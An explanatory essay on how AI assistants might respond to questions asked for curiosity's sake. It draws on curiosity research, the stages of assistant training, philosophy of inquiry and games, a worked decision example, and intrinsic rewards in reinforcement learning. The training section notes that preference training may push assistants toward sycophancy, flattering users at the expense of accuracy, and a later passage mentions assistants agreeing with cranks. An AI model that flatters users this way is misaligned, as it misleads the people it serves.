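# How AI assistants should treat questions that users pursue for their own sake

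## Inquiry for its own sake and assistants built to complete tasks

An AI assistant is a language model that a company has trained to reply to people's messages and carry out their requests. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the most familiar. People use assistants to write code, draft letters and plan journeys, but they also ask questions whose answers they will never use, such as why the planets keep their orbits or whether numbers exist. How an assistant should respond to these questions is not obvious, because developers largely build assistants to complete tasks and score them on whether they do, and a person who is only curious may not have a task in mind.

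OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, includes a worked example. A user who has been thinking about orbits asks how the planets keep circling the sun "perfectly, year after year", and adds that it is "kind of incredible". An assistant could reply in one sentence that gravity keeps pulling the planet toward the sun while the planet's sideways motion keeps it from falling in. If the user had asked in the middle of another task, such as working on a spreadsheet, the assistant could give that sentence and ask whether to return to the task. The assistant could instead take the question further by explaining that the orbits are not perfect, as the user's word "perfectly" suggests. They are ellipses, and the planets pull on one another. Over billions of years, those small pulls add up in ways that astronomers cannot compute exactly. The assistant might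 then ask what the user thinks would happen to the Earth if it slowed down a little.

OpenAI approves of a reply that agrees the orbits are remarkable, explains them by gravity and inertia, mentions that they are elliptical, and asks whether the user wonders about anything else in astronomy. It rejects a one-sentence explanation as accurate but detached, and a reply about an "elliptical dance" as more enthusiastic than the user. However, the approved reply misleadingly attributes the orbits to a "delicate balance", since a planet that moved slightly faster would follow a slightly larger ellipse. Its closing question would also fit almost any message about space, and invites a user who wanted to think about orbits to change the subject.

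Inquiry for its own sake means asking and thinking about a question because one values the activity or the understanding, rather than to use the answer for something else. A goal-directed assistant is an AI system whose makers have trained or instructed it to bring about outcomes a user asks for, and who judge it by whether it does. A speculative question is one that no available evidence settles, so a good reply explores possibilities and makes clear how sure one can be of each. People can pursue both settled and speculative questions for their own sake. Physicists settled the main part of the orbit question centuries ago, while whether numbers exist is still open. People can also have practical reasons for asking speculative questions, as when an investor with money at stake asks whether an untested drug will work.

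It is normal to want answers that have no practical use. *The Demand for and Avoidance of Information* develops a theory of why people seek some information and avoid other information. It cites several earlier experiments in which people made real sacrifices to satisfy their curiosity about things of no practical use to them. In *The Desire for Knowledge and Wisdom*, Golman and Loewenstein treat knowledge as something people value for its own sake.

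### Four wants behind one message

The remark about orbits could come from someone who wants a fact, perhaps a parent who couldn't answer a child's question at dinner. One correct sentence is enough for this person, and anything more takes up their time.

A question could also come from someone who wants to understand. This person may already know the word "gravity" and still not see why the Earth doesn't fall into the sun. They understand when they can work out a new case alone, such as what the planets would do if the sun lost half its mass. A correct sentence may not help them get there, but a longer explanation, a diagram or a well-chosen question could.

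A third possibility is that the user enjoys thinking about the question. A thorough explanation can spoil that, just as giving someone the solution spoils a crossword they have just started. Some users want company. They may be thinking about the planets late at night and want to mention it to somebody. A warm reply with little physics might suit them better than a lecture.

These wants overlap, and a person can move from one to another within a few messages. They are also hard to tell apart in text, since "it's kind of incredible" fits all four. The user's next message is usually more informative than the first. A "thanks" may mean the user is satisfied, while "but then why doesn't the moon drift off?" may mean they want to keep exploring. But the assistant has to send its first reply before it sees that message.

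The same ambiguity affects the questions that an assistant asks. *What Makes a Question Curious* (Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues, 2026) separates curiosity-oriented questions from questions that serve other functions. Curiosity-oriented questions, such as "What assumption are you making here?", invite the user to examine reasons, assumptions, alternatives or evidence. The paper classifies "Would you like me to continue?" as engagement maintenance, because it serves to keep the conversation going. It puts questions about format or missing details in further categories, as questions that help the model do the task. A user who wants to understand something may welcome a question about assumptions, while one who wanted a fact could find it tiresome.

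### What psychologists mean by curiosity

Three accounts from psychology bear on whether an assistant should give the answer immediately. Daniel Berlyne, who did much of the early experimental work, studied what triggers curiosity. Drawing on Berlyne and later writers, Borah and colleagues give the usual list of triggers as novelty, complexity and ambiguity. Shin and Kim (2019) explain in *Homo Curious* that Berlyne called such properties "collative" because a person notices them by collating information from different sources, including what they already know. For example, an ellipse is surprising only to someone who expected a circle. Shin and Kim also describe a refinement by Day, who proposed in 1982 that people are curious when uncertainty is moderate, bored when it is lower and anxious when it is higher. If this is right, the effect of an immediate answer depends on how much uncertainty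 it leaves. An answer that removes every ambiguity should end the curiosity. One that settles the main point and reveals a new irregularity should sustain it, and one that introduces six complications might discourage the user from continuing.

*The psychology of curiosity* (Loewenstein, 1994) moved the source of curiosity from the object to the person, describing curiosity as a form of deprivation that arises when someone perceives a gap in what they know. On this account, curiosity is intense and passes quickly, and satisfying it tends to disappoint. This seems a strong reason to answer at once, because the missing information relieves the feeling. But the account also explains how a partial answer can make people more curious. Live Science's *Curiosity's Evil Twin Can Drive You Insane* describes an experiment in which Loewenstein and colleagues had volunteers click on squares to uncover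 pictures. Some found a different animal behind each square, and others found pieces of a single animal. Those uncovering pieces clicked more, apparently because each piece showed them how much of the picture was still missing.

Jordan Litman argued that curiosity comes in two forms, a felt lack and a pleasant interest in which the person looks forward to finding out. The first is close to what Loewenstein described. Litman and Jimerson (2004), in *The Measurement of Curiosity As a Feeling of Deprivation*, characterise it by uncertainty and tension, and they tried out 27 questionnaire items on 321 people to measure it. Someone who feels a lack should be glad of an immediate answer, while someone who feels interest loses part of the pleasure if the answer comes too soon. Most people presumably feel some of each, and Noordewier (2020), reviewing later research, concludes that whether curiosity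 feels good or bad depends on which motive is stronger at the time. The length of the wait also seems to matter. WAMC's *Is Curiosity a Positive or Negative Feeling* (2017) reports that, among equally curious people, curiosity felt worse to those who faced a long wait for the answer.

Metcalfe, Kennedy-Pyers and Vuorre (2021), in *Curiosity and the desire for agency*, found that students waited longer to reveal the answer to a question when they were curious about it, which suggests that curiosity is not simply a wish to have the answer. The participants were Columbia University undergraduates, 26 in one experiment and 24 in each of two more. They read general-knowledge questions with one-word answers and rated or reported their curiosity about each. They could then press one button to reveal the whole answer at any moment, or another to reveal it one letter at a time. In the second experiment,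 they waited 4.19 seconds when curious and 3.08 seconds when not, and took 3.27 letters as hints compared with 2.02. The third experiment excluded questions whose answers students claimed to know, since they might have lacked curiosity about those and clicked straight through, and the pattern held. However, the difference in waiting was only about a second, and a quick search of memory can turn up the answer to a trivia question in a way that it can't for a question about the existence of numbers.

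Hsiung, Poh and colleagues (2023), in *Curiosity evolves as information unfolds*, used a slower task with 2,043 people. Participants watched videos of 20 to 30 seconds in which a line drawing gradually turned into a familiar object. During the videos, they guessed what the object was, rated their curiosity, and chose whether to keep watching or stop. If they stopped, about half of them never saw the finished drawing, while the rest saw it immediately. Higher curiosity went with continuing to watch in both groups. Among viewers who could skip to the finished drawing, each standard deviation of curiosity multiplied the odds of continuing by about 1.9 when the computer set the pauses and about 1.65 when viewers chose when to pause. Among those who couldn't, the figures were roughly 2.2 and 2.4. Higher curiosity also went with more enjoyment and more tension at the same time, which fits Litman's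 view that curiosity has two sides.

The shortcut did make people watch less overall, though. The drop came mainly after wrong guesses, when they still had something to find out. An assistant is the same kind of shortcut for nearly any question with a known answer.

Other work gives reasons not to make people wait. Molnar and Golman (2024) argue in *Impatience for information* that curiosity is highly transient, so immediate answers tempt people who may lose their motivation if they have to wait. In *Urges now, interests later*, Dan, Leshkowitz and colleagues (2025) divide curiosity into a hot "urge" that rises and fades fast, such as wanting to know a celebrity's whereabouts, and a cooler, steadier "interest", such as wanting to know about art or science. In their forced-choice experiments with 702 participants, people were biased toward the urge questions when the answer would come immediately.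 A person's choice on the spot can therefore be a poor guide to what they would choose for later.

Together, the experiments favour letting users decide when to get the answer. The students and video viewers who put off the answer could get it by pressing a button. Neither experiment tested what happens when someone asks for an answer and gets a question back, so they do not support an assistant that withholds what it knows.

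### How companies train assistants

Companies train assistants in stages, and some stages favour completing tasks over exploring questions more strongly than others. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text that includes manuals and exam answers, but also letters, dialogues and long arguments on philosophy forums. Nothing in pretraining favours completing tasks, so a pretrained model will continue a rambling conversation as readily as a recipe.

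Developers then train the model to imitate good replies written by people or generated by another model. A typical example pairs a request with a complete response, and the model learns this format along with the content. Unless developers include long conversations in which two people think something through, the model gets little practice at leaving a question open.

The next stage is learning from preferences. People, or other models, read two replies to the same message and pick the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which gives any reply a score. In the usual set-up, the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))), where r_A and r_B are the two scores. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the raters' choices, then adjusts the assistant so that it produces high-scoring replies more often. A rater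 who reads only one reply can see the value of a full explanation of orbits, but the value of a good question appears two or three messages later, after the rater has moved on. The rater may also have no curiosity about orbits. Even a curious rater is choosing on the spot, which is the condition under which Dan and colleagues found a bias toward urges.

Borah and colleagues note, citing earlier research, that preference training may also encourage sycophancy, or telling users what pleases them at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Speculative questions are probably more exposed to this than factual ones. A user can look up the date of a battle, but can't look up whether a theory of time is as profound as an assistant says.

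In the remaining stage, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, the model attempts problems whose results a program can verify, such as by matching a mathematical answer or running tests on code. The model is rewarded for success and, over many attempts, learns to do more of whatever preceded it. This can produce a good deal of exploration. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) mentions that the company once had to instruct models to show their work on hard calculations before answering, and that newer models learn to do so through reinforcement learning. But the model explores here to reach an answer that someone else already has. A speculative question has no answer key, so developers cannot use it at this stage unless they find another way to score the reply.

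A company can work against these pressures. It can choose different examples, instruct its raters differently, or write curiosity into its rules, as OpenAI does. Researchers have also built agents that earn reward from their own surprise or learning, though mostly in settings very unlike conversation.

How an assistant responds also depends on the operator, the business or developer that deploys the model and sets its instructions. These instructions are usually in a system prompt, which the model receives before the user's first message and which the user usually does not see. OpenAI calls the operator the "developer" and reserves "system" for its own messages. Under its rules, the developer's instructions outrank the user's when the two conflict, so a question about orbits may get a long reply in a general chat app and a polite refusal from a bank's customer-service bot.

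Two questions still need evidence. The first is what the user wants, which the opening message seldom shows and the user may not have decided. The second is whether the assistant needs curiosity of its own to provide it. The sources describe an assistant's curiosity in different terms. OpenAI writes of an assistant that "genuinely enjoys the process of getting closer to the truth", whereas Borah and colleagues use "model curiosity" only for the observable questions a model asks, and attribute no inner state to it. An assistant might serve a user's curiosity very well without having anything like interest itself. One with a strong drive toward novelty might keep pulling the conversation away from the planets when the user wanted to think about them.

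## Arguments about what an assistant should do when the inquiry is the point

An amateur might spend a weekend trying to prove, for pleasure, that among any 51 different whole numbers from 1 to 100, one must divide another. They have noticed that 50 numbers would not be enough, because none of the numbers from 51 to 100 divides another, but now they are stuck. They describe this to an assistant, which gives them the whole proof. Every whole number from 1 to 100 is an odd number doubled zero or more times, and there are only 50 odd numbers in that range. Two of the 51 chosen numbers must therefore come from the same odd number, and the smaller divides the larger.

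The reply is correct and short, but how much it helped depends on whether the amateur wanted to have the proof or find it themselves. Philosophers explain the difference between these wants in several ways.

### Activities that are their own end

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle distinguishes ends that are activities from ends that are products of an activity. A shipbuilder works for the sake of a ship, and in such cases Aristotle thinks the product is better than the work. If the amateur's proof is like the ship, an assistant helps them by delivering it at once. By contrast, Aristotle argues in Book 10 that people love contemplation for its own sake, since nothing comes of it apart from the contemplating, and he concludes that it is the highest form of happiness.

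When Aristotle praises contemplation, he has in mind people exercising an understanding they already have. He expects those who have knowledge to spend their time more pleasantly than those who are still looking for it. On this view, an assistant that explains well why the planets keep their orbits spoils nothing and gives the user something to contemplate. Aristotle adds that a wise person can contemplate alone, though perhaps better with "fellow-workers", which is some support for an assistant that goes on thinking with the user after it has answered.

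Kieran Setiya, a philosopher at MIT, draws a related distinction between telic and atelic activities. Telic activities, from the Greek *telos* or goal, aim at a point where they are complete, as writing a book does, while atelic activities have no such point. In MIT News' *How philosophy can solve your midlife crisis*, Setiya's atelic examples include reading, parenting and "thinking about philosophy", and he observes that nobody could complete the project of spending time with friends. He worries about lives made up only of projects, which the article quotes him as calling "self-subversive" because they aim at extinguishing the things that give them meaning.

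People usually pursue a project they can finish and an activity that has no end at the same time. *Telic/atelic* (2023), a post on a philosophy course's blog, quotes Setiya as saying that he is writing a book, which he hopes to finish, while thinking about the ways in which life is hard, which has no end. He thinks it matters which of the two a person values. The amateur is likewise proving one theorem while doing mathematics, and will still have mathematics to do if an assistant completes the proof. Setiya's distinction therefore gives less reason to hold back an answer than it first appears to. The amateur still loses one problem, which matters little if they have a book of others but a great deal if they have been attached to this one for years.

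C. Thi Nguyen's account of games fits the amateur more closely. *Games and the Art of Agency* (Nguyen, 2019) starts from the philosopher Bernard Suits's definition of playing a game as voluntarily trying to overcome unnecessary obstacles. Marathon runners, for example, want to reach the finish line but won't take a taxi there. Nguyen distinguishes achievement play, in which people want to win for its own sake or for what winning brings them, from striving play, in which they temporarily take on the goal of winning for the sake of the struggle. He notes that people can approach mountain climbing, and even academic research, in the way Suits describes.

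Part of Nguyen's evidence for striving play is an example about racquetball. He plays with his wife for health and enjoyment, and imagines that a professional offers free lessons to him alone. Someone who simply wanted to win should accept. Nguyen thinks it is reasonable to refuse, even though he tries wholeheartedly to win while he is playing, because the lessons would make the games unbalanced and less fun. Similarly, an amateur may badly want to solve a problem and still decline to look up the solution. An assistant that volunteers the proof to that amateur is rather like a professional who gives Nguyen the lessons after he has refused them.

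### The argument and its premises

These accounts support a short argument against always finishing the work.

1. To help someone is to serve that person's ends.
2. Some people who bring a question to an assistant have an activity as their end, such as working something out, and not only its result.
3. If someone else completes the work, the person does not get the activity and may lose the chance of it.
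4. So an assistant that completes the work can fail to help.

Helping someone can reasonably be understood as serving their ends, but a striving player's ends can conflict. Nguyen argues that players can't become absorbed unless they put the purpose of the struggle out of mind and treat winning almost as an end in itself. While absorbed, the amateur wants the proof. If they type "just tell me", they may be giving up the game, which they are free to do, or they may be expressing a wish they took on only while working on the problem. What they decided outside the struggle, like Nguyen's refusal of lessons, is better evidence of what they value, so a request made at the start, such as "hints only", deserves some weight later.

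If an amateur decides on Friday to work alone and asks an assistant to withhold the solution, that request shouldn't override a clear change of mind on Saturday night. Camp, replying to Nguyen in *Agency, Stability, and Permeability in "Games"*, agrees that human agency is fluid, but objects that Nguyen's analysis still relies on enduring selves with goals of their own. If Camp is right to doubt such selves, Friday's decision has no special claim to be what the amateur really wants. An assistant that still refused to give the solution would be taking one side in the amateur's disagreement with themselves. It could reasonably mention the earlier request once, and then answer.

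The argument assumes that some people pursue an activity as an end in itself, which the leading philosophical models of curiosity seem to challenge. According to *Two kinds of curiosity* (2024), these models treat curiosity as a desire directed at a question, which knowledge of the answer satisfies. If all curiosity were like this, a curious person would always want the answer, and thinking would only be a way to get it. *Two kinds of curiosity* argues that the models miss a form of curiosity directed at an object that matters to the person emotionally as well as intellectually, and compares it to the love that Plato describes in the *Symposium*. Someone who was curious about prime numbers in this way would be glad of a theorem about primes, but no theorem would end their interest. The argument about assistants needs only some users like this, or like Nguyen's striving player. How common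 they are is an empirical question.

Another question is what an amateur stands to lose when an assistant can solve the problem faster. In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, the philosopher Lederman (2026) considers the broader question of whether human life would lose something irreplaceable if AI made all the discoveries. Lederman grew up thinking that discovery was valuable in its own right, but now thinks its value lies in what it brings about, such as the discoverer's joy, the understanding, or the solution of a practical problem. If an alien turned out to have found penicillin long before Alexander Fleming, Fleming's life would seem no worse, because he still relieved a great deal of suffering.

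On this view, the amateur can still have the joy of finding a proof that mathematicians found decades ago, or that an assistant could produce in seconds, but they lose that joy if the assistant tells them the proof. However, Lederman also says that understanding matters, and the proof provides it. If the amateur was never going to think of reducing each number to an odd one, telling them gives them understanding without depriving them of any joy they would otherwise have had. The case for telling someone therefore gets stronger the longer they have been stuck.

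The remaining premise is that nobody can do an activity by letting someone else complete it. This clearly holds for the marathon runner who takes a taxi. It holds less well for the person wondering about planets, who can keep wondering after hearing about gravity and may have more to wonder about. Even in the puzzle, some of the work may not be part of the pleasure. The amateur might happily let an assistant check a hundred cases and still resent a clue about odd numbers. Suits calls the rules that forbid efficient means the "constitutive rules" of a game. Everyone can read these rules in chess or basketball, but the amateur's are private, and the amateur may not have decided on them until an assistant breaks one.

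A hint can also add to the pleasure. Nguyen describes a harmony that players feel when their abilities are only just equal to the challenge, and a problem that is far too hard offers little of it. He disagrees with the philosopher Tom Hurka, who thinks difficulty itself is the point of a game's rules. On Hurka's view, every hint would take away some of the problem's value for the amateur. But if Nguyen is right, a suggestion to try sorting the hundred numbers into fifty groups might improve the amateur's weekend, because the amateur would still have to find the right groups.

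### Efficiency, open pursuit and staying on task

The argument shows only that finishing the work *can* fail to help, so an assistant might still do best to finish it as a rule. A long exploratory reply costs more to generate and wastes the time of a user who only wanted a fact. After a short answer, the user can still ask for more.

Jane Friedman's *The Epistemic and the Zetetic* (2020) offers a theory of inquiry that supports this preference for efficiency. Friedman calls the norms of inquiry "zetetic", from a Greek word for seeking. Her central principle is that people who want to figure out a question ought to take the necessary means to do so. Her example is someone in the window business who stands outside Grand Central Station for an hour to count the windows of the Chrysler Building. The usual norms of knowledge always permit people to learn what they can, and there is a vast amount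 to learn on that street, but the person will miscount unless they ignore nearly all of it. By the same reasoning, an assistant that adds tides and comets to an answer about orbits makes it harder for the user to learn the one thing they asked about.

But Friedman's principle requires inquirers to take the means to whatever end they have, and an amateur who wants to find a proof personally cannot do that by reading it. Friedman also discusses only urgent inquiries, in which the person needs an answer very soon, to avoid hard questions about how long someone may put off pursuing a goal. Questions that people ask for their own sake are seldom that urgent.

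The reply that users can always ask for more doesn't cover every case. Once the amateur has read the proof, they can no longer work it out for themselves. People also can't ask about things they don't know exist, such as the slow changes in the planets' orbits. Simpson (2022), in *Norms of Inquiry, Student-Led Learning, and Epistemic Paternalism*, points out that the evidence that settles one question often raises others, and that these may turn out to be why the person cared about the original question. An efficient assistant could address the second problem by adding one sentence about what remains puzzling, without adding six paragraphs.

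Open pursuit goes further, following a question wherever it becomes interesting without asking what the result is for. The classic defence is *The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge* (1939), by the American educator Abraham Flexner. He recalls telling the industrialist George Eastman that Marconi's contribution to radio was "practically negligible". He credited James Clerk Maxwell, who worked out the theory, and Heinrich Hertz, who detected the waves, neither of whom was interested in practical uses. Flexner also describes Paul Ehrlich, who as a seventeen-year-old student in Strasbourg neglected his dissections and covered his desk with coloured spots. When his professor, Wilhelm von Waldeyer, asked what he was doing, Ehrlich said "Ich probiere", which Flexner translates as "I am trying" or "I am just fooling". Waldeyer let him carry on, and hospitals later relied on the blood-staining methods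 Ehrlich developed.

These stories are weak evidence about how often idle curiosity leads to something useful, because Flexner picked them from the successes. But his case doesn't depend on them, because he holds that the satisfaction an inquiry brings to an individual is enough to justify it, whether or not it proves useful. This is the part of his essay that applies to the amateur, whose theorem is neither new nor useful.

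Flexner also admits that freedom of inquiry will waste some money and free "some harmless cranks". The cranks may do themselves more harm when an assistant agrees with whatever they propose, and some real conversations have gone badly in this way. As for the waste, it matters whose resources are used. Simpson observes that people constantly choose between learning new things and reflecting on what they already know, and that it is seldom obvious which would do them more good. Strong interest in a question is itself a good reason to spend effort on it, since people learn more when they are interested. That makes the user the best judge of whether a puzzle is worth their time. But an operator often pays for the long replies, and may judge differently.

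Flexner mostly asks institutions to leave curious people alone. In his example, Waldeyer let his student Paul Ehrlich experiment with dyes and did not suggest others. This supports an assistant that follows the user's curiosity, but it gives little support to one that keeps introducing its own questions.

Staying on task is the most restrictive of the three approaches, and in many settings it is plainly right. A company that deploys an assistant to help customers with their accounts pays for the replies and has to deal with the mistakes, so it can reasonably decide that the assistant won't discuss whether numbers exist. AI companies' published rules let operators set such limits. Even Flexner accepted that usefulness must come first in schools of engineering and law. And even without an operator's instruction, it would be presumptuous for an assistant to start discussing the history of zero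 when the user has asked it to fix a spreadsheet.

If a user working on a spreadsheet brings up the history of zero, it may be presumptuous to steer them back, since they know the spreadsheet is unfinished. Falbo (2023), in *Should Epistemology Take the Zetetic Turn?*, argues against Jane Friedman that norms of inquiry are practical rather than distinctively epistemic. If so, how firmly an assistant should hold someone to a task depends on practical facts, such as what the task is worth and when it is due. An assistant could fairly mention a deadline the user had told it about. Without a deadline or an operator restriction, it has little reason to treat the digression as a lapse.

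### Paternalism and shared inquiry

Simpson defines epistemic paternalism as interfering with someone's inquiry, without consulting them, in order to benefit them epistemically, for instance by improving their knowledge or understanding. An assistant fits this definition if, without asking, it withholds a proof so that an amateur can have the satisfaction of finding it. It also fits if, without asking, it volunteers the proof because it assumes that knowing is better than not knowing. Simpson counts both withholding information and making people attend to it as interference, so neither giving nor withholding the answer is neutral by default.

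Simpson objects to paternalism because helpers rarely know enough to do it well. Suppose you overhear a library visitor say that she wants books on the Vietnam War, and you hide an unreliable one before she reaches the shelf. This may help her, but her interest could shift to wartime photography or the battles her father fought in, and the unreliable book might have been a good place to start on a related topic. You would have found this out by talking to her. Simpson's model of good help is a chess coach who knows far more than the trainee about openings and endgames and advises her on what to study, but lets her choose. The trainee knows things the coach doesn't, including whether she can take in anything new that day.

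This rules out some versions of open pursuit, such as the view that an assistant should keep the search going as long as possible because the amateur enjoys it. Nguyen tells of a friend's ten-year-old son who enjoyed winning at Monopoly so much that he kept giving his father money to save him from bankruptcy. The boy hadn't understood that the struggle is absorbing only while the players are really trying to finish it. An assistant that delayed its hints to make a puzzle last would be making a similar mistake on the user's behalf.

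Some users may want a partner more than a coach. Daniel C. Friedman, in *Zetetic Rights and Wrong(ing)s*, argues that people who inquire together have rights against one another: to aid, to freedom from interference, and to a say in how the inquiry goes. In his main example, two scientists lead a joint investigation of the gene-editing tool CRISPR. One of them settles a central question after some sketches with a junior colleague, and tells the colleague to order materials and start on the patent documents. Besides any complaint about careless reasoning, the other scientist can object that they were supposed to be working it out together.

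An amateur who had written "let's work on this together" might have a similar complaint about an assistant that sent back a finished proof. The comparison is imperfect because Friedman models group inquiry as people sharing an intention to answer a question, and it is doubtful whether an assistant can share such an intention. But the user still has an interest in contributing, which is the basis of the right Friedman describes. He also allows that partners can agree for one of them to step back at some point. Many people who send an assistant a question want that arrangement, and would be puzzled if it asked for their thoughts first.

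### A decision example with invented numbers

An assistant usually has to choose a reply before it knows what the user wants. A calculation with invented numbers shows how the choice depends on the odds. Suppose there are only two types of user, and the ideal reply for each is worth 1. Let *c* be the value lost to delay and annoyance when the assistant asks which reply they want.

| Reply | Worth to a user who wants an answer | Worth to a user who wants to explore |
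|---|---|---|
| Answer | 1 | 0.3 |
| Explore | 0.4 | 1 |
| Ask which is wanted | 1 − *c* | 1 − *c* |
| Short answer that leaves a line open | 0.85 | 0.8 |

Let *p* be the chance that the user wants to explore. Answering is worth (1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × 0.3 on average, or 1 − 0.7*p*. Exploring is worth (1 − *p*) × 0.4 + *p* × 1, or 0.4 + 0.6*p*. The two are equal when 1.3*p* = 0.6, so exploring is better once *p* exceeds about 0.46. The threshold is slightly below one half because answering someone who wanted to explore loses 0.7, while exploring with someone who wanted an answer loses 0.6.

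According to the efficiency argument, 0.3 is too low a value for a plain answer to users who want to explore, if they can easily ask for more. If the value is 0.7 instead, exploring is better only when *p* is above about 0.67. That adjustment seems fair for the question about orbits, but not for the mathematics puzzle, because asking for more can't undo having seen the answer.

If the assistant can also ask, and asking reduces the value of the response by 0.1, then asking is worth 0.9 whoever the user is. This is always better than the short answer with an opening, which is never worth more than 0.85. It is better than answering when *p* is above about 0.14 and better than exploring when *p* is below about 0.83, so asking is the best option between those values. Its advantage over the better of answering and exploring is greatest near the old threshold of 0.46, where both are worth about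 0.68.

If asking lowers the value of a reply by 0.2, it is worth 0.8. The short answer with an opening is worth 0.85 − 0.05*p*, which is more than asking unless the user is certain to want to explore, when the two are equal. It is the best of the four replies when *p* is between about 0.23 and 0.69. Below that range the assistant should simply answer, and above it the assistant should explore. In the case of the planets, a short answer with an opening might explain the orbits in two sentences and mention that they slowly change. This answers a user who wanted a fact and gives one who wanted to think a topic to pursue.

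The penalty for asking a question could easily exceed 0.2 for someone reading on a phone who wanted a single sentence, though even 0.2 may sound high. The calculation also assumes that users know what they want and that the assistant always acts correctly on what they tell it. If one user in ten gives the wrong indication and gets the wrong kind of reply, asking with a penalty of 0.1 is worth between 0.83 and 0.84, about the same as the short answer with an opening.

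The puzzle needs different values, because even a short answer gives away the trick. If we lower the worth of the short answer to 0.3 for someone who wants to explore, it is never better than a plain answer. With a penalty of 0.2 for asking, asking is again the best choice for any *p* between about 0.29 and 0.67. The assistant can reduce that penalty by putting something useful in the question. For example, it could suggest sorting the hundred numbers into fifty groups and ask whether the amateur would like to try that or see the proof.

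## Curiosity as a reward in reinforcement learning

Researchers have been trying to build curious machines since at least 1991, mostly in reinforcement learning. In this field, an agent is a program that observes the state of an environment, such as a video game, and takes actions. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, so that it collects more total reward.

This works well when rewards are frequent, but an agent that never reaches a reward has nothing to learn from. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, rewards can be hundreds of steps apart even for a player who makes no mistakes. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards et al., 2018) notes that an agent acting at random finds the key in the first room once every few hundred thousand steps, and gets out of the room once every few million.

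The usual remedy is to pay the agent for exploring. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the basic formula:

total reward = extrinsic reward + weight × intrinsic reward

The extrinsic reward, such as points in a game, comes from the task. The agent computes the intrinsic reward from its own experience. The designer sets the weight of the intrinsic reward and can reduce it during training. Researchers call the intrinsic reward "curiosity", but the word refers to a number used in training and implies nothing about whether the agent enjoys finding things out.

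### What the intrinsic reward can measure

The simplest intrinsic reward depends on visit counts. If the agent has been in a state *n* times, the bonus might be 1/*n* or 1/√*n*. With 1/√*n*, the bonus is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. Counting works poorly when the agent sees images, because it may never see the same screen twice. Some researchers therefore use pseudo-counts, which give a new screen a count above zero if it resembles earlier ones.

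In another approach, the agent learns a model that predicts what will follow each action, and its intrinsic reward is the size of the model's error. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed this in 1991. A common version of this reward is surprisal, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. With natural logarithms, an outcome with a probability of 1/2 gives a reward of 0.69, and one with a probability of 1/100 gives 4.6.

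Predicting raw images causes a difficulty that Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, illustrate with leaves moving in a breeze. No model can predict where every leaf will be, so the error stays high, although the leaves make no difference to the agent. Pathak and colleagues trained one network to work out, from two successive images, which action the agent had taken between them. Information about the leaves doesn't help with that, so the features the network learns should leave them out. A second network then predicts the next state in terms of those features, and the intrinsic reward is

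(η/2) × ‖predicted features − actual features‖²

where η is a scaling factor and the double bars stand for the distance between the two lists of numbers. With this reward alone, and no points from the game, their agent crossed a good part of the first level of Super Mario Bros.

A year later, in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents with prediction error as their only reward in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. They also hid the signal that a game had ended, since it can reveal what the game rewards. Agents using features like Pathak's still scored higher than a random player in 75% of the Atari games. Breakout shows how this can happen. As the ball knocks out bricks, the remaining pattern becomes more complicated and harder to predict, whereas losing the last life restores the full wall, which the agent has seen many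 times. An agent rewarded for prediction error therefore learns to stay alive and keep hitting bricks.

Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers, like architects and gardeners, are good at arranging things so that exploring leads people through the task. Curious agents did worse than random play in Atlantis and Ice Hockey, where exploring apparently doesn't lead players through the task.

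In random network distillation, the agent predicts a property of the current screen instead of predicting the next screen. A network with random, fixed weights turns each screen into a list of arbitrary numbers. A second network learns to reproduce them, and its error is the bonus. The error is high on unfamiliar screens and falls as the agent sees more like them, so it works much like a visit count. In 2018 this method set a record on Montezuma's Revenge, with an average score of 8,152, compared with 2,497 for the same training algorithm without a bonus and 4,753 for an average human.

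However, the agent only occasionally completed the first level. A player needs two keys for the last two doors, and so has to leave two easier doors shut. Opening an easier door earned an immediate reward, and the bonus for saving keys was too small to outweigh it.

Information gain measures how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs. The agent assigns a probability to each hypothesis about how its environment works, and the reward is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the probabilities after the observation differ from those before it. Suppose an agent thinks a door is equally likely to be locked or unlocked. Trying the handle tells the agent which it is and earns one bit, and trying it again earns nothing. Tossing a coin that the agent knows to be fair also earns nothing, although every toss has a surprisal of one bit.

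Learning progress, a closely related reward, compares how well the agent's model predicts an event before and after learning from it, for instance by log *p*(after) − log *p*(before). Schmidhuber also proposed this in 1991, and later restated it in terms of compression. A learner that sees no pattern in the first thousand square numbers has to store every one, but once it notices the rule, it can store a single line instead. In *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity*, Schmidhuber (2007) proposes rewarding the improvement in compression, so the learner is rewarded when it notices the rule but not for contemplating it afterwards.

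Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, defines interestingness as the steepness of the learning curve. He thinks it motivates infants, pure mathematicians and comedians as well as machines, which is a broad claim for a single quantity. The definition also does not account for the pleasure that Aristotle found in contemplating what one already knows. But of all the intrinsic rewards, interestingness comes closest to inquiry for its own sake, because a regularity can be interesting in this sense whether or not anyone has a use for it.

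### The noisy television

Suppose an agent in a maze can watch either of two televisions. One shows pure noise, so the agent's prediction error stays at 1.0 forever. The other shows a pattern that the agent can learn.

| Visit | Error on noise | Error on pattern | Drop in error on noise | Drop in error on pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | – | – |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
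| 4 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

If the reward is the error, the agent gets 4.0 from four visits to the noise and 1.5 from four visits to the pattern. The gap widens, and by the fourth visit the noise gives ten times as much reward, so the agent learns to stay in front of it. If the reward is the drop in error, the agent gets nothing from the noise and 0.7 from the pattern. That reward runs out as the agent masters the pattern, and the agent is then free to look elsewhere.

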